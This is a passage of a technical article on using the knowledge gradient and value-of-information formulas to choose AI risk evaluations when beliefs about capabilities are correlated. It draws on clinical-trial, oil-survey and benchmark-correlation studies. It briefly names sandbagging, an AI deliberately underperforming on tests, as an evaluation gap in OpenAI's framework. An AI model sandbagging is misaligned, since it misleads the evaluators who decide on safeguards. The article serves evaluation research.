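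*On the Finite-Time Performance of the Knowledge Gradient Algorithm* (Li and Gao, 2022) derives upper and lower bounds on the algorithm's probability of error and expected opportunity cost after a limited number of tests, again for independent options. *Online Learning with Regularized Knowledge Gradients* (2022) covers a related problem in which every trial is also a real decision with its own payoff. It introduces a modified knowledge gradient whose average loss per trial shrinks towards zero, also under independent beliefs.

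Wang and Powell (2016), in *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy*, proved a guarantee that can also apply to correlated beliefs. It requires the value of information to be submodular, meaning that a test adds less value the more tests the evaluator has already run. Under this condition, the knowledge gradient achieves at least 1 − ((N − 1)/N)^N of the best possible gain from N tests. This is 75 percent for two tests, 67 percent for five, and never less than 63 percent.

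The condition is hard to satisfy. Wang and Powell show that with noisy tests and independent normal beliefs, there are always some results that make a further test more valuable. For instance, a good score for the second-best option brings it closer to the leader, which makes testing the leader more useful. They therefore use a weaker condition that has to hold only on average. Even this can fail when tests are very noisy, for the same reason that one-step lookahead can reject a test that would be valuable if repeated. They prove that the weaker condition holds for two independent options with equal estimates, but for correlated beliefs an evaluator has to check it numerically.

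Their guarantee is also based on the value each possible allocation of tests would have if the evaluator had fixed it in advance, which leaves out the benefit of using earlier results to choose later tests. The 63 percent figure therefore does not guarantee how well an adaptive evaluation programme will do. Wang and Powell conclude from their experiments that theoretical guarantees do not reliably indicate which policy will work best on a particular problem.

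### Comparison with simpler rules

When measurements have no noise, a common alternative to the knowledge gradient is expected improvement, which can also use correlated beliefs. It chooses the point with the largest expected improvement over the best value measured so far. This rule would be optimal for the last measurement if the experimenter had to choose a measured point in the end. The knowledge gradient drops that restriction, so it also counts cases in which a measurement shows that an unmeasured neighbour is probably better. Similarly, an evaluator could adopt an untested safeguard configuration based on trials of similar ones.

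Correlated beliefs can be useful even when the correlations are only estimates. Wang and Powell simulated a business choosing among 100 quantities of stock to order without knowing demand. They estimated the correlations from an initial round of measurements. The knowledge gradient learned faster with these correlated beliefs than with independent ones. But in their wider set of experiments with independent beliefs, no policy was best on every problem or by every measure.

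### Running several tests at once

Evaluators often run tests in parallel, and choosing the tests with the highest individual knowledge gradients can be wasteful. Tests of two nearly identical configurations will have nearly identical knowledge gradients, so if one ranks first, the other will rank just below it, even though the first test will reveal most of what the second could.

In the example with light, standard and strict safeguards, suppose the developer could also try a near-copy of the strict configuration. A trial of either the strict configuration or its near-copy is worth 0.56 units alone. Running both is almost like running one of them twice, which cuts the noise variance from 10 to 5 and raises the total value to 0.71. The second trial therefore adds 0.14 units, a quarter of its individual value. A trial of something quite different could easily add more, even if it were worth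 only 0.3 alone.

Tests can also be worth more together than separately. Suppose a configuration trails the current favourite, whose value is known, by 1.5 units. The belief about the trailing configuration has a variance of 1. The noise in a trial consists of a shared error from the test set-up and fresh noise, each with a variance of 0.5. One trial is worth 0.004 units. A calibration run that measures the shared error exactly is worth nothing alone, because it gives no information about either configuration. The trial and the calibration run together are worth 0.011 units, more than twice the value of the trial alone.

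Wu and Frazier (2016), in *The Parallel Knowledge Gradient Method for Batch Bayesian Optimization*, handle both effects by valuing the batch as a whole. The definition matches that for a single test, except that the evaluator chooses the best option after seeing all the results. A batch of q tests has q random variables instead of the single Z, so the formula based on crossing lines no longer applies. Wu and Frazier instead estimate the value by simulation. They draw a random set of results, update every estimate, record the highest, and average over many draws. To find a good batch, they estimate how the value would change if each test moved slightly, then adjust all the tests together to increase it.

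This method was tested against several others that choose batches of four measurements. Without noise, it was clearly better on three standard test functions and slightly worse than the best rival on a fourth. Its advantage was larger with noisy measurements, which is encouraging for AI evaluation, where scores are rarely exact.

The method also works when tests finish at different times. Wu and Frazier choose new tests while others are still running by calculating the value of the running and new tests together, but varying only the new ones. An evaluator waiting for a month-long study with human experts could use this to choose automated tests that complement the study.

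### Options on a continuous scale

Some choices have no natural list of options. A developer might set the strictness of a filter anywhere between 0 and 1, for example. A Gaussian process extends the joint normal belief to this case. It is a normal prior over a whole function, in which nearby or similar inputs have correlated values. A common choice for the covariance between the values at settings h_i and h_j is

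Σ_ij = σ² exp(−ζ (h_i − h_j)²)

where σ² is the variance at each setting and ζ controls how quickly the correlation fades with distance. A small ζ implies a smooth function, so that one test gives information about a wide range of settings.

Scott, Frazier and Powell (2011), in *The Correlated Knowledge Gradient for Simulation Optimization of Continuous Parameters*, adapted the method to such problems. They are difficult because the definition of h includes a maximum over infinitely many options. One solution is to replace the continuous range with a well-chosen finite set. Wu and Frazier draw 1,000 points where the maximum or minimum is likely to be, given the current beliefs, and add the points already measured and the candidates for the next batch. They redraw the set after each round, so it concentrates on the promising regions. *Discretization-free Knowledge Gradient Methods for Bayesian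 Optimization* (2017) presents a version that doesn't need a finite set.

### Choosing treatments in a clinical trial

Medical researchers face a similar problem when choosing one dose of a drug from many. Similar doses tend to have similar effects, so each patient's outcome also provides evidence about neighbouring doses. *Bayesian Sequential Learning for Clinical Trials of Multiple Correlated Medical Interventions* (Chick, Gans and Yapar, 2021) designs trials to maximise the expected monetary value of the health benefit to future patients, minus the cost of the trial.

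The researchers compared policies on an artificial problem with 80 options from the 2009 paper by Frazier, Powell and Dayanik, with a Gaussian process prior and 1 million future patients. They tested two levels of correlation, in which options ten steps apart had a correlation of 0.77 or 0.20. Their own policy, which modelled the correlations, needed about 20 observations to learn as much as a similar policy with independent beliefs learned from more than 100. All the policies that modelled the correlations performed better when the correlation was stronger. These simulations assumed that the researchers had the right prior, so they show how many observations correlated beliefs can save when the correlations are correct.

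Chick and colleagues also tried always testing the treatment with the most uncertain value. After 200 patients at the weaker correlation, this policy had an expected opportunity cost of 7,387, compared with 860 for the knowledge gradient. It used many of its measurements on treatments that were unlikely to be the best.

Chick and colleagues' main policy looks many steps ahead and takes about 10,000 times as long to compute as the knowledge gradient, which looks only one step ahead. After 100 patients, the two policies' results were statistically indistinguishable.

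A study of public transport offers some further support. Yoon and Chow (2023), in *A sequential transit network design algorithm with optimal learning under correlated beliefs*, simulated an operator that extends its routes one segment at a time and learns about demand from the passengers on each new segment. In a network based on New York City, exploring with correlated beliefs generally worked better than always choosing the extension that looked best at the time.

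The knowledge gradient was much less successful at deciding when to stop. Chick and colleagues used it to choose each patient's treatment and compared several stopping rules. One rule stopped the trial when no further batch of patients on any single treatment was worth its cost. The table compares this rule with trials of a fixed length and gives all costs as multiples of the cost of one patient.

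| Stopping rule | Average number of patients | Opportunity cost | Total cost | Chance of choosing the best treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gradient | 45 | 4,055 | 4,100 | 76% |
| Fixed at 200 patients | 200 | 860 | 1,060 | 89% |
| Fixed at 493 patients | 493 | 316 | 809 | 94% |

This rule allowed for batches of any size, the usual remedy for undervaluing noisy tests. It still stopped far too early because it calculated the value of batches on only one treatment at a time, which left out the value of adaptively testing several.

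The trial length of 493 patients was chosen by simulating many possible trials in advance and finding the length with the lowest expected total cost. An AI evaluator could likewise simulate the whole evaluation programme from the prior to set the budget, then use the knowledge gradient to decide how to spend it. Chick and colleagues also suggest repeating this calculation after every result and continuing as long as some number of further tests, chosen adaptively, would be worth more than they cost.

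## Choosing tests when each risk has its own decision

Risk evaluators decide whether to act on each risk, and they may add safeguards against several risks or none. They rarely have to pick a single best question, whereas a trial of 80 doses ends with the choice of one dose. In 2025, OpenAI adopted rules that treat each risk separately. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of capability, High and Critical, each with specific commitments. The commitments also differ between risks. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the rules, High capability in biology or chemistry triggers security controls and protections against misuse, while only cyber capability triggers safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

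With correlated beliefs, one test can affect many of these decisions at once. Its value is the sum of what it adds to each decision.

### One term for each decision

Suppose that μ_j is the estimated net benefit of safeguards against risk j. Without further testing, the evaluator adds the safeguards if μ_j is positive, so the decision is worth max(μ_j, 0). After test x, the estimate will be μ_j + s_j(x)Z, where Z is a standard normal variable, and the decision will be worth max(μ_j + s_j(x)Z, 0). The average increase is the same as for a single question, |s_j(x)| f(−|μ_j| / |s_j(x)|), with f(z) = φ(z) + zΦ(z). Multiplying by a severity weight w_j and adding over all the risks gives

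value of test x = Σ_j w_j |s_j(x)| f(−|μ_j| / |s_j(x)|)

If the test cannot change a risk's estimate, that risk adds nothing to the test's value. The formula uses the absolute size of the update because a test whose high scores lower an estimate is as useful as one whose high scores raise it. If the decision threshold is not zero, |μ_j| becomes the distance from the estimate to the threshold.

The same Z moves every estimate, so the gains on different decisions are correlated. The correlation doesn't complicate the formula, because the average total gain is the sum of the average gains even when they are correlated.

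If the net benefit of each level of safeguards rises linearly with the true value, a question with two thresholds, such as High and Critical, contributes two terms. Each term has its own distance and its own weight, which is the extra benefit per unit from moving up a level.

The formula assumes that the decisions are separate, so that safeguards against cyberattack don't use up the budget for other safeguards, and that the evaluator cares only about the expected total. When the three risks in the invented example competed for one safeguards team, every test was worth less than a ten-millionth of a unit. The same tests are worth far more when each risk has its own decision.

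### Ranking the three tests

The estimates in the example are 1.5 for software work, 0.1 for cyberattack and −0.2 for AI research, and all the weights are 1. To value what test 1, the software test, adds to the cyberattack decision, the evaluator takes its update size for that question, 0.57, and divides the distance of 0.1 by it to get 0.177. Since f(−0.177) is 0.317, the term is 0.566 × 0.317 = 0.179. The other terms follow in the same way:

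| | Software decision | Cyberattack decision | AI research decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 (software work) | 0.004 | 0.179 | 0.140 | 0.323 |
| Test 2 (cyberattack) | 0.001 | 0.235 | 0.040 | 0.276 |
| Test 3 (AI research) | 0.001 | 0.070 | 0.193 | 0.264 |

Test 1 ranks first when the evaluator's beliefs are correlated. An evaluator with independent beliefs would count only the effect of each test on its own question. The three tests would then be worth 0.004, 0.235 and 0.193, so test 2 would rank first and test 1 would seem not worth running.

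The decision about software safeguards is nearly settled in both cases. About 99 percent of the value of test 1 comes from the other two decisions, which are close to their thresholds. The software test has a 43 percent chance of reversing the cyberattack decision, and the cyberattack test has a 44 percent chance. For the AI research decision, the chances are 36 percent with the software test and 24 percent with the cyberattack test.

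Now suppose the evaluator runs test 1 and it returns 0.5. The estimates fall to 1.0, −0.3 and −0.6, and the values become:

| | Software decision | Cyberattack decision | AI research decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 (software work) | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.004 | 0.037 |
| Test 2 (cyberattack) | 0.000 | 0.093 | 0.000 | 0.093 |
| Test 3 (AI research) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

The cyberattack test comes next, by a wide margin. The low score moved the cyberattack and AI research estimates further from zero, which reduced the value of all three tests, but it did not cause the change in ranking. If test 1 had returned the expected 1.5, no estimate would have moved, the three tests would be worth 0.140, 0.163 and 0.126, and the cyberattack test would still come next.

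The ranking changed because the evaluator now knows more about software ability. Test 1 was informative about the other risks because it measured that ability, so a second software test would have an update size of 0.33 for the cyberattack question, down from 0.57. The cyberattack test also measures the part of cyberattack risk that is unrelated to software work, so its update size for that question falls only from 0.71 to 0.52.

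The score does affect which of the two specific tests to choose. A score above about 1.6 would have left the AI research estimate closer to zero than the cyberattack estimate. After a score of 2.5, for example, the AI research test would be worth 0.124 and the cyberattack test 0.048. An evaluator should therefore recalculate after each result instead of fixing the order in advance.

### Severity weights and costs

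A severity weight converts each question's estimates into a common unit. If the estimates are already net benefits in the same unit, as in the example, every weight should be 1, and raising the weight for a severe risk would count its severity twice. If the estimates are test scores, w_j is the net benefit of safeguards for each point above the threshold.

Choosing these weights means comparing different kinds of harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* offers one rough reference point, because its definition of severe harm covers both the death or grave injury of thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

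The evaluator seldom needs precise weights and can instead check whether a plausible change in them would alter the ranking. If the estimates in the example were test scores, test 1 would stay ahead until the weight on cyberattack exceeded about 1.9 times the weight on the other risks. At a weight of 3, the tests would be worth 0.68, 0.75 and 0.40, and the cyberattack test would come first. An evaluator who thinks cyberattack deserves between 1 and 1.5 times the weight of the other risks can therefore run the software test without settling the exact figure.

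When tests differ in price, the evaluator divides the value of each by its cost and chooses the one with the highest ratio. The software test still ranks first if it costs up to 17 percent more than the cyberattack test. Ding, Hong and colleagues (2019) built this division into their version of the method in *Knowledge Gradient for Selection with Covariates*. In their simulation, the cost of a sample varied 16-fold between alternatives. A policy that ignored these differences still converged to the right decisions, but it made worse decisions on a limited budget.

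Choosing by the ratio can be a mistake when the budget is almost gone. Suppose an evaluator has five days left, a one-day test worth 0.10 units and a five-day study worth 0.40. The test has the higher value per day, 0.10 compared with 0.08, but running it would leave too little time for the study. If no other tests are available, the evaluator should run the study. The ratio also doesn't determine when to stop testing. To decide that, the evaluator has to express a test's value and the time it takes in the same unit and check that the value is larger.

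### Choosing several tests together

Geologists who decide where to drill for oil face a similar problem. Each site needs its own decision, and a survey of one site also gives information about its neighbours. Bhattacharjya, Eidsvik and Mukerji (2012), in *The value of information in portfolio problems with dependent projects*, derived the value of surveying any chosen subset of projects when the decision-maker may accept as many as look profitable. Their result is the same sum of terms, with an update size that covers the whole batch K:

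s_j(K)² = Σ_jK (Σ_KK + Λ)⁻¹ Σ_Kj

Here Σ_jK holds the covariances of question j with the tested questions, Σ_KK is the covariance matrix of the tested questions, and Λ holds the noise variances. The batch will lower the variance of question j by s_j(K)².

The value of a batch of tests is much easier to calculate when each risk has its own decision than when the decision is to choose one option from many, where the calculation generally requires simulation. The batch shifts each risk's estimate by a single normally distributed amount, so the exact formula still works.

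In the three-risk example, the best pair of tests leaves out the best single test, which is the software test (test 1). The cyberattack and AI research tests (tests 2 and 3) are together worth 0.445 units, compared with 0.409 for tests 1 and 2 and 0.406 for tests 1 and 3. The software test overlaps heavily with both of the others, whereas those two overlap little with each other and together also give a good estimate of software risk.

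Adapting to the first result doesn't fully make up for this. An evaluator who runs the software test, then picks the best second test based on the score, gains about 0.436 units on average. That is 2 percent less than running tests 2 and 3 regardless of the results. The evaluator should run the software test first if they may have to decide after one test, but should compare pairs of tests if they are certain to have time for two.

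An evaluator who ignored correlations altogether would also run tests 2 and 3 but would gain only 0.428, because each score would change only the decision about its own risk. Using correlations can therefore improve the decisions that follow testing even when it does not improve the choice of tests.

The benefit can be much larger when there are many decisions and few tests. Bhattacharjya and colleagues considered 100 projects with average profits of zero, so every decision was a close call. When the correlation between projects was about 0.8, surveying five of them was worth about 89 percent as much as surveying all 100, according to their formula. With no correlation, it would be worth 5 percent as much. When all the projects were surveyed, higher correlation also narrowed the gap in value between accurate and inaccurate surveys, because the many noisy measurements of other projects gave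 information about each one. A developer with many related risks might therefore do better to buy several cheap, noisy tests than one expensive test, provided that the noisy tests do not share the same error.

When the correlation between projects faded with distance, surveying projects spread across the area was worth more than surveying the same number bunched in the corners. This is a reason for an AI evaluator not to spend a small budget on several tests of the same narrow skill.

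Bhattacharjya and colleagues also applied the formula to the Glitne oil field in the North Sea, which they divided into 625 units. The value of further surveys peaked when drilling cost about $15 million per unit. If drilling were much cheaper, the company would drill anyway, and if it were much more expensive, hardly any survey result would justify drilling. The value of AI evaluations should depend on the cost of safeguards in the same way, since very cheap safeguards are worth adding without a test.

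### Questions that no test measures

Some of the most important questions have no direct test. For example, nobody can run a trial of large-scale misuse to find out how likely it is after release. OpenAI's 2025 rules also set aside some "Research Categories", including autonomous replication and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes these as emerging risks that are not well understood or lack adequate evaluation methods.

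The formula can include such questions without any change. The evaluator adds the question to the sum, with its own estimate, weight and covariances, but does not add it to the list of available tests. Its estimate can then change only through spillover. Conversely, a test of general coding ability, on which no safeguard depends, goes on the list of tests but has no term of its own in the sum. If the developer had already committed to the software safeguards in the example, test 1 would also have no term of its own, but it would still be worth 0.319 units and come first.

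Suppose the evaluator adds a fourth question to the example, about the risk of large-scale misuse. This risk is measured in points above or below the level that would justify restricting access to the model. The estimate is −0.1, the variance is 1, and the correlations are 0.5 with software work, 0.6 with cyberattack and 0.3 with AI research. For each unit of weight, the misuse decision adds 0.097 to the value of test 1, 0.124 to test 2 and 0.044 to test 3. If restricting access brings 3 units of net benefit for each point above that level, misuse has a weight of 3. The totals are then 0.61, 0.65 and 0.40, so the cyberattack test now has the highest value. An evaluator who ignored misuse because no test measures it would wrongly choose the software test.

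Even if the evaluator knew the other three risks perfectly, 63 percent of the variance on the misuse question would remain. Misuse also depends on things that capability tests do not measure, such as how many people want to cause harm and how well defenders respond. After enough capability tests, the evaluator would learn more about misuse from other evidence, such as reports of how people have misused earlier models.

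The correlations with an untestable question are also hard to check, because no score will measure it directly. The ranking above depends on an assumed difference between 0.5 and 0.6. If both correlations were 0.5, the misuse decision would add the same amount to tests 1 and 2, and the software test would still rank higher. Evaluators should calculate the ranking with several plausible correlations and be wary of a choice that depends on small differences between the correlations.

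### A single decision about release

Sometimes one decision depends on several risks. For example, developers who sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice assess whether the risks they have identified are acceptable, then decide whether to continue developing the model, put it on the market or use it (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025).

If the decision depends on a weighted sum of the risks, the evaluator has to combine the update sizes before calculating the value. The sum has its own update size, S(x), and the test has a single term:

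S(x) = Σ_j w_j s_j(x)

value of test x = |S(x)| f(−gap / |S(x)|)

The gap is the distance from the estimated sum to the decision threshold. The signs of the update sizes now matter, because movements in the same direction add up and movements in opposite directions cancel.

The first effect shows up in a variant of the example with the same numbers. Suppose each quantity is the harm that delaying the release would prevent, and the delay would do 2 units of harm. The estimates of prevented harm add up to 1.4, a gap of 0.6 below the harm from delaying, so the developer plans to release the model. The software test has a combined update size of 0.71 + 0.57 + 0.57 = 1.84 (summed before rounding) and is worth 0.47 units. Each of the other tests has a combined update size of 1.56 and is worth 0.37. They tie because it no longer matters which individual risk is close to zero. Broad tests do especially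 well here because they update every estimate in the sum at once.

An informative test can be worthless if its effects on different risks cancel. Suppose a high score on a coding test would raise the estimated risk of cyberattack but lower the estimated risk of accidental damage from faulty code. Each update size is 0.5 in absolute value, and each estimate is 0.1 from its threshold. The test is worth 0.31 units if each risk has its own decision, but nothing if a single release decision gives the risks equal weight, because the two changes then cancel exactly.

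A weighted sum also lets a low risk in one area offset a high risk in another, which the European code does not seem to permit. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must repeat assessment and mitigation until the model reaches an acceptable level of risk across all the identified risks. One unacceptable risk then blocks the release, and until the developer reduces it, tests of the other risks cannot change the outcome. A developer under such a rule makes a series of separate decisions about mitigations before deciding whether to release the model. The formula with one term per risk suits those earlier decisions better than a weighted sum.

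### The integrated knowledge gradient

The closest published theory is the integrated knowledge gradient, which adds up the value of a measurement over many related decisions. Pearce and Branke (2017), in *Efficient Information Collection on Portfolios*, developed it for choosing the best tool for each of many tasks, such as the best algorithm for each type of optimisation problem. Each measurement applies one tool to one task and returns a noisy score. Similar tasks have correlated results, so the score also helps predict how well the tool would do on other tasks. The aim is to minimise the total opportunity cost, with each task weighted by its importance.

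Pearce and Branke's problem becomes the evaluator's if each task is a risk and the two tools are adding safeguards and leaving them out. Leaving them out has a known value of zero, so the difference between the tools' estimated values is the estimated net benefit of safeguards, and their formula reduces to the one above. They use a Gaussian process to calculate correlations from the tasks' features, but the formula works with any covariance matrix.

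Like the knowledge gradient for a single choice, the policy is optimal when one measurement remains. Pearce and Branke prove that the policy finds the best tool for every task as the number of measurements goes to infinity.

Ding and colleagues extended the theory to decisions that vary continuously. In personalised medicine, for example, the best treatment may depend on a patient's age and weight, and the sum over decisions becomes an integral over all possible patients:

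value of measuring treatment i at x = (1 / c_i(x)) ∫ |s_i(v, x)| f(−gap_i(v) / |s_i(v, x)|) γ(v) dv

Here x describes the patient in the trial, v describes any patient who might benefit, γ(v) is the weight on that type of patient, and c_i(x) is the cost of the measurement. The noise can vary by patient type.

They proved that this policy is consistent, meaning that with an unlimited budget it identifies the best treatment for every type of patient. In the proof, they first show that the policy measures every treatment infinitely often. They then show that these measurements remove all uncertainty about the treatment, even for types of patient that never appeared in the trial, because sufficiently similar patients have almost perfectly correlated results.

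The proof requires every type of patient to have a positive weight and the experimenter to be able to take measurements anywhere in the range. AI evaluators often cannot meet these conditions, and measuring anywhere in the range is impossible for a question such as large-scale misuse.

### How much spillover helps in simulations

Pearce and Branke tested the policy on 500 simulated tasks, with 3, 5 or 8 tools and 100 measurements per tool. They compared it with a simpler policy that ignores spillover when choosing a measurement but still uses it when updating beliefs. Both policies chose measurements one at a time after an initial round. A third method spread all the measurements across the tasks in advance and interpreted them with the same kind of correlated beliefs. The table shows the average opportunity cost at the end.

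| Tasks | Tools | Fixed design | Ignores spillover when choosing | Counts spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 3 | 15.06 | 1.69 | 1.61 |
| Evenly spread | 8 | 26.44 | 1.54 | 1.46 |
| Two clusters | 3 | 10.13 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Two clusters | 8 | 17.10 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The largest gain by far came from choosing each measurement based on earlier results. The policy that counted spillover needed 49 to 67 percent fewer measurements than the fixed design to reach the same opportunity cost. Its final opportunity cost was only 1 to 9 percent lower than that of the policy that ignored spillover when choosing, across all six cases. For the pairs of tests in the three-risk example, much of the benefit of correlations also comes from how the evaluator interprets the results.

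These final figures probably understate the value of spillover to an AI evaluator, who may have to stop after a few tests. When the tasks formed clusters, the difference between the two policies was largest soon after the initial round. The policy that ignored spillover was more likely to measure isolated tasks early, which were very uncertain but gave little information about other tasks. It became more efficient once it had measured them.

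A follow-up study, *Efficient Expected Improvement Estimation for Continuous Multiple Ranking and Selection* (Pearce and Branke, 2017), found a clearer benefit from counting spillover. It used four alternatives and a continuous range of problems, with 200 measurements in total. In one version, problems became steadily more common towards one edge of the range. The policy that counted only the benefit to the measured problem favoured this edge. The policy that counted spillover measured further inside the range, where each result was relevant to problems on all sides, and ended with a significantly lower opportunity cost. An evaluator who always tests the most severe risk directly could similarly miss tests that are relevant to more risks.

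The study also found that leaving out problems with only a weak prior correlation with the measured one made the calculation much faster without noticeably worsening the results. This is rarely necessary for AI evaluations, because with 100 questions and 100 possible tests, the full formula has only 10,000 terms.

The calculation takes longer when each decision has many options. *Contextual Ranking and Selection with Gaussian Processes* (Cakmak, Gao and Zhou, 2022) proposes a faster rule, which finds the decision where the leading option and a rival are hardest to tell apart, then measures one of the two. In the paper's experiments, it performed about as well as the integrated knowledge gradient. But the rule is designed to maximise the probability of correct decisions and does not weight risks by severity when choosing measurements. It would suit an evaluator whose mistakes are all about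 equally serious better than one who faces both minor and catastrophic risks.

Cakmak and colleagues also show that correlations between decisions do not affect how fast the probability of error falls in the long run. With enough direct measurements of every question, an evaluator no longer needs indirect evidence. Correlations are most useful when tests are scarce, but that is also when the evaluator has the fewest results from the new model to check the correlations against.

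## Estimating correlations from earlier models and expert judgement

An evaluator who has run only a few tests on a new model has to take the covariance matrix from elsewhere. The best source is the benchmark results of earlier models, but many risk questions have no such results. For those, the evaluator can compare written descriptions of the questions or ask experts.

### Correlations from past scores

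In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) estimates correlations from score matrices, which are tables of past results with one row per AI model and one column per benchmark. The first step is to standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A standardised score of 1 is one standard deviation above the benchmark's mean, whatever units the benchmark uses. The correlation between two benchmarks is, in effect, the average product of their standardised scores across models.

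Correlations between benchmarks are easy to estimate if every model has taken every benchmark, but this is rare. For tables that are at least 90 percent complete and have at least as many models as benchmarks, Smola calculates each correlation from the models that have scores on both benchmarks. In sparser tables, each correlation would come from a different small group of models, and the estimates could contradict one another. Smola uses expectation maximisation (EM) for these tables. EM starts from a rough covariance matrix and predicts each model's missing scores from the scores it has. It then recalculates the means and covariances from the completed table, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing significantly. The predicted scores fall exactly on a regression line, so treating them as real scores would overstate the correlations. EM corrects for this by adding back the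 variance that the predictions leave unexplained.

EM assumes that scores are missing at random, meaning that knowing a score is missing doesn't help predict its value once we know the model's other scores. Smola thinks this is unlikely, because a model's age, provider and popularity affect which benchmarks people run on it.

When EM has fewer models (n) than benchmarks (N), Smola also shrinks the correlations, multiplying each by 1 − α, where α = (N − n)/N. With 40 models and 50 benchmarks, α is 0.2, and a correlation of 0.8 becomes 0.64. Shrinking reduces the influence of large correlations that arose by chance.

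The resulting matrices show that benchmarks are highly redundant. A principal component is a weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. In three of Smola's matrices, a few components capture 90 percent of it:

| Score matrix | Models | Benchmarks | Scores present | Components for 90% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test | 5,452 | 57 subjects | 100% | 2 |
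| Text-embedding tasks | 263 | 56 | 77% | 6 |
| Pooled from nine leaderboards | 118 | 114 | 31% | 8 |

Estimated correlations can also be badly wrong. BenchPress, a fourth matrix, covers 83 models and 49 benchmarks, with 34 percent of the scores present. Smola calculated how well five selected benchmarks would predict the others if the estimated correlations were exact, then measured how well they predicted the scores of held-out models. On MMLU, the five subjects should have explained 92.1 percent of the variance and actually explained 92.0 percent. On BenchPress, the five benchmarks should have explained 76 percent, but the predictions were slightly worse than always guessing the average score.

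Smola attributes this to too few BenchPress models having scores on the same benchmarks. The overall proportion of missing scores would not have revealed the problem, because the pooled matrix is missing slightly more and five benchmarks still explained about 60 percent of its variance. The shrinkage rule did not help either, because BenchPress has more models than benchmarks and α was therefore zero. An evaluator should therefore check that the correlations predict the scores of some held-out earlier models before applying them to a new model.

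Small samples give very imprecise correlations. If two benchmarks have a measured correlation of 0.73 across 5 shared models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.43 to 0.98. With 50 shared models, it runs from 0.57 to 0.84. Even these intervals are too narrow if many of the models are variants of one another.

The evaluator has to correct the correlations for measurement error before scaling them by the standard deviations of the beliefs about the new model. Shared errors make the correlation between two benchmarks' scores too high, and independent noise makes it too low. If independent noise accounts for 20 percent of the variance of each benchmark's scores, a correlation of 0.6 between the scores implies a correlation of 0.75 between the true values.

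Benchmark scores are not normally distributed. Statistical tests rejected normality for all 57 MMLU subjects and all 56 text-embedding tasks. This has little effect on the predictions, because the updating equation for the means gives the best linear prediction for any distribution with the same means and covariances. It can affect the knowledge gradient more, because that also depends on how likely a result is to move an estimate across a threshold, which depends on the shape of the distribution.

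### The general capability factor

Much of the correlation between benchmarks exists because some models are better than others at almost everything. Psychologists noticed the same pattern in people's test results and called the common factor g. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in this sense describes how strongly abilities correlate rather than how many abilities someone has.

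Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses this pattern to combine many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the data behind the index. The first principal component captured about half the variance, and its weights on the benchmarks were all positive and of similar size. A second component was barely distinguishable from noise. Models scored highly on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

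Epoch AI also found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, were nearly as correlated as benchmarks from the same category.

A strong general factor has two possible explanations. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

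The explanation matters to an evaluator because, if the abilities are separate, a developer could raise a model's cyberattack skill alone by training it heavily on cyberattack tasks. Correlations from earlier models, whose developers improved everything together, would then make a mediocre coding score look far more reassuring than it is.

### From a population of models to one new model

Even accurate correlations across many models can be wrong for a belief about one new model. The evaluator usually knows a lot about that model already, such as how much computing power went into training it or how it scored on standard benchmarks, and differences in these account for much of the correlation across models. For example, Epoch AI's data on one measure run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.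 But an evaluator of a 2026 model already knows that it is much better than GPT-2 XL, so a result that confirms this shouldn't change any estimate.

The relevant quantity is the partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between questions j and k once the evaluator knows a third quantity g, such as an overall capability index:

partial correlation = (ρ_jk − ρ_jg ρ_kg) / √((1 − ρ_jg²)(1 − ρ_kg²))

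The numerator is the updating equation for covariances applied to a noiseless test of g, and the denominator rescales the result using the remaining variances. If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.73 across earlier models, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with the index, their partial correlation is (0.73 − 0.64) / 0.36 = 0.25.

The evaluator often knows the index only roughly. If a fraction v of the index's original variance remains, the covariance between the two benchmarks is 0.09 + 0.64v, and each has a variance of 0.36 + 0.64v. The table also gives the update size for the second benchmark when the evaluator tests the first with a noise variance of 0.1.

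| Knowledge of the index | Variance of each benchmark | Covariance | Correlation | Update size for the other benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (v = 1) | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Within about half a standard deviation (v = 0.25) | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Exact (v = 0) | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

An evaluator who knew the index exactly but used the population covariance matrix would overestimate the spillover more than fivefold. The population matrix is right only if the evaluator knows nothing about the model except that it is another AI model.

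Partial correlations are sensitive to small changes in the inputs. If each benchmark's correlation with the index were 0.85 instead of 0.8, the partial correlation would be only 0.03. At 0.90, the median that Epoch AI reports between its index and individual benchmarks, it would be −0.42. Readers should not take that last figure literally, since medians over different pairs may not describe any actual pair. An evaluator should calculate partial correlations from the scores themselves.

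Epoch AI fits a curve for each benchmark that gives the expected score at each value of the index. Subtracting this expected score from each model's actual score, then correlating the remainders, gives an estimate of the partial correlations. Because the benchmarks are part of the index, this subtraction biases the estimates downwards. For a simple average of N similar benchmarks, the bias is −1/(N − 1), which is negligible for 39 benchmarks (−0.03) but severe for three (−0.5).

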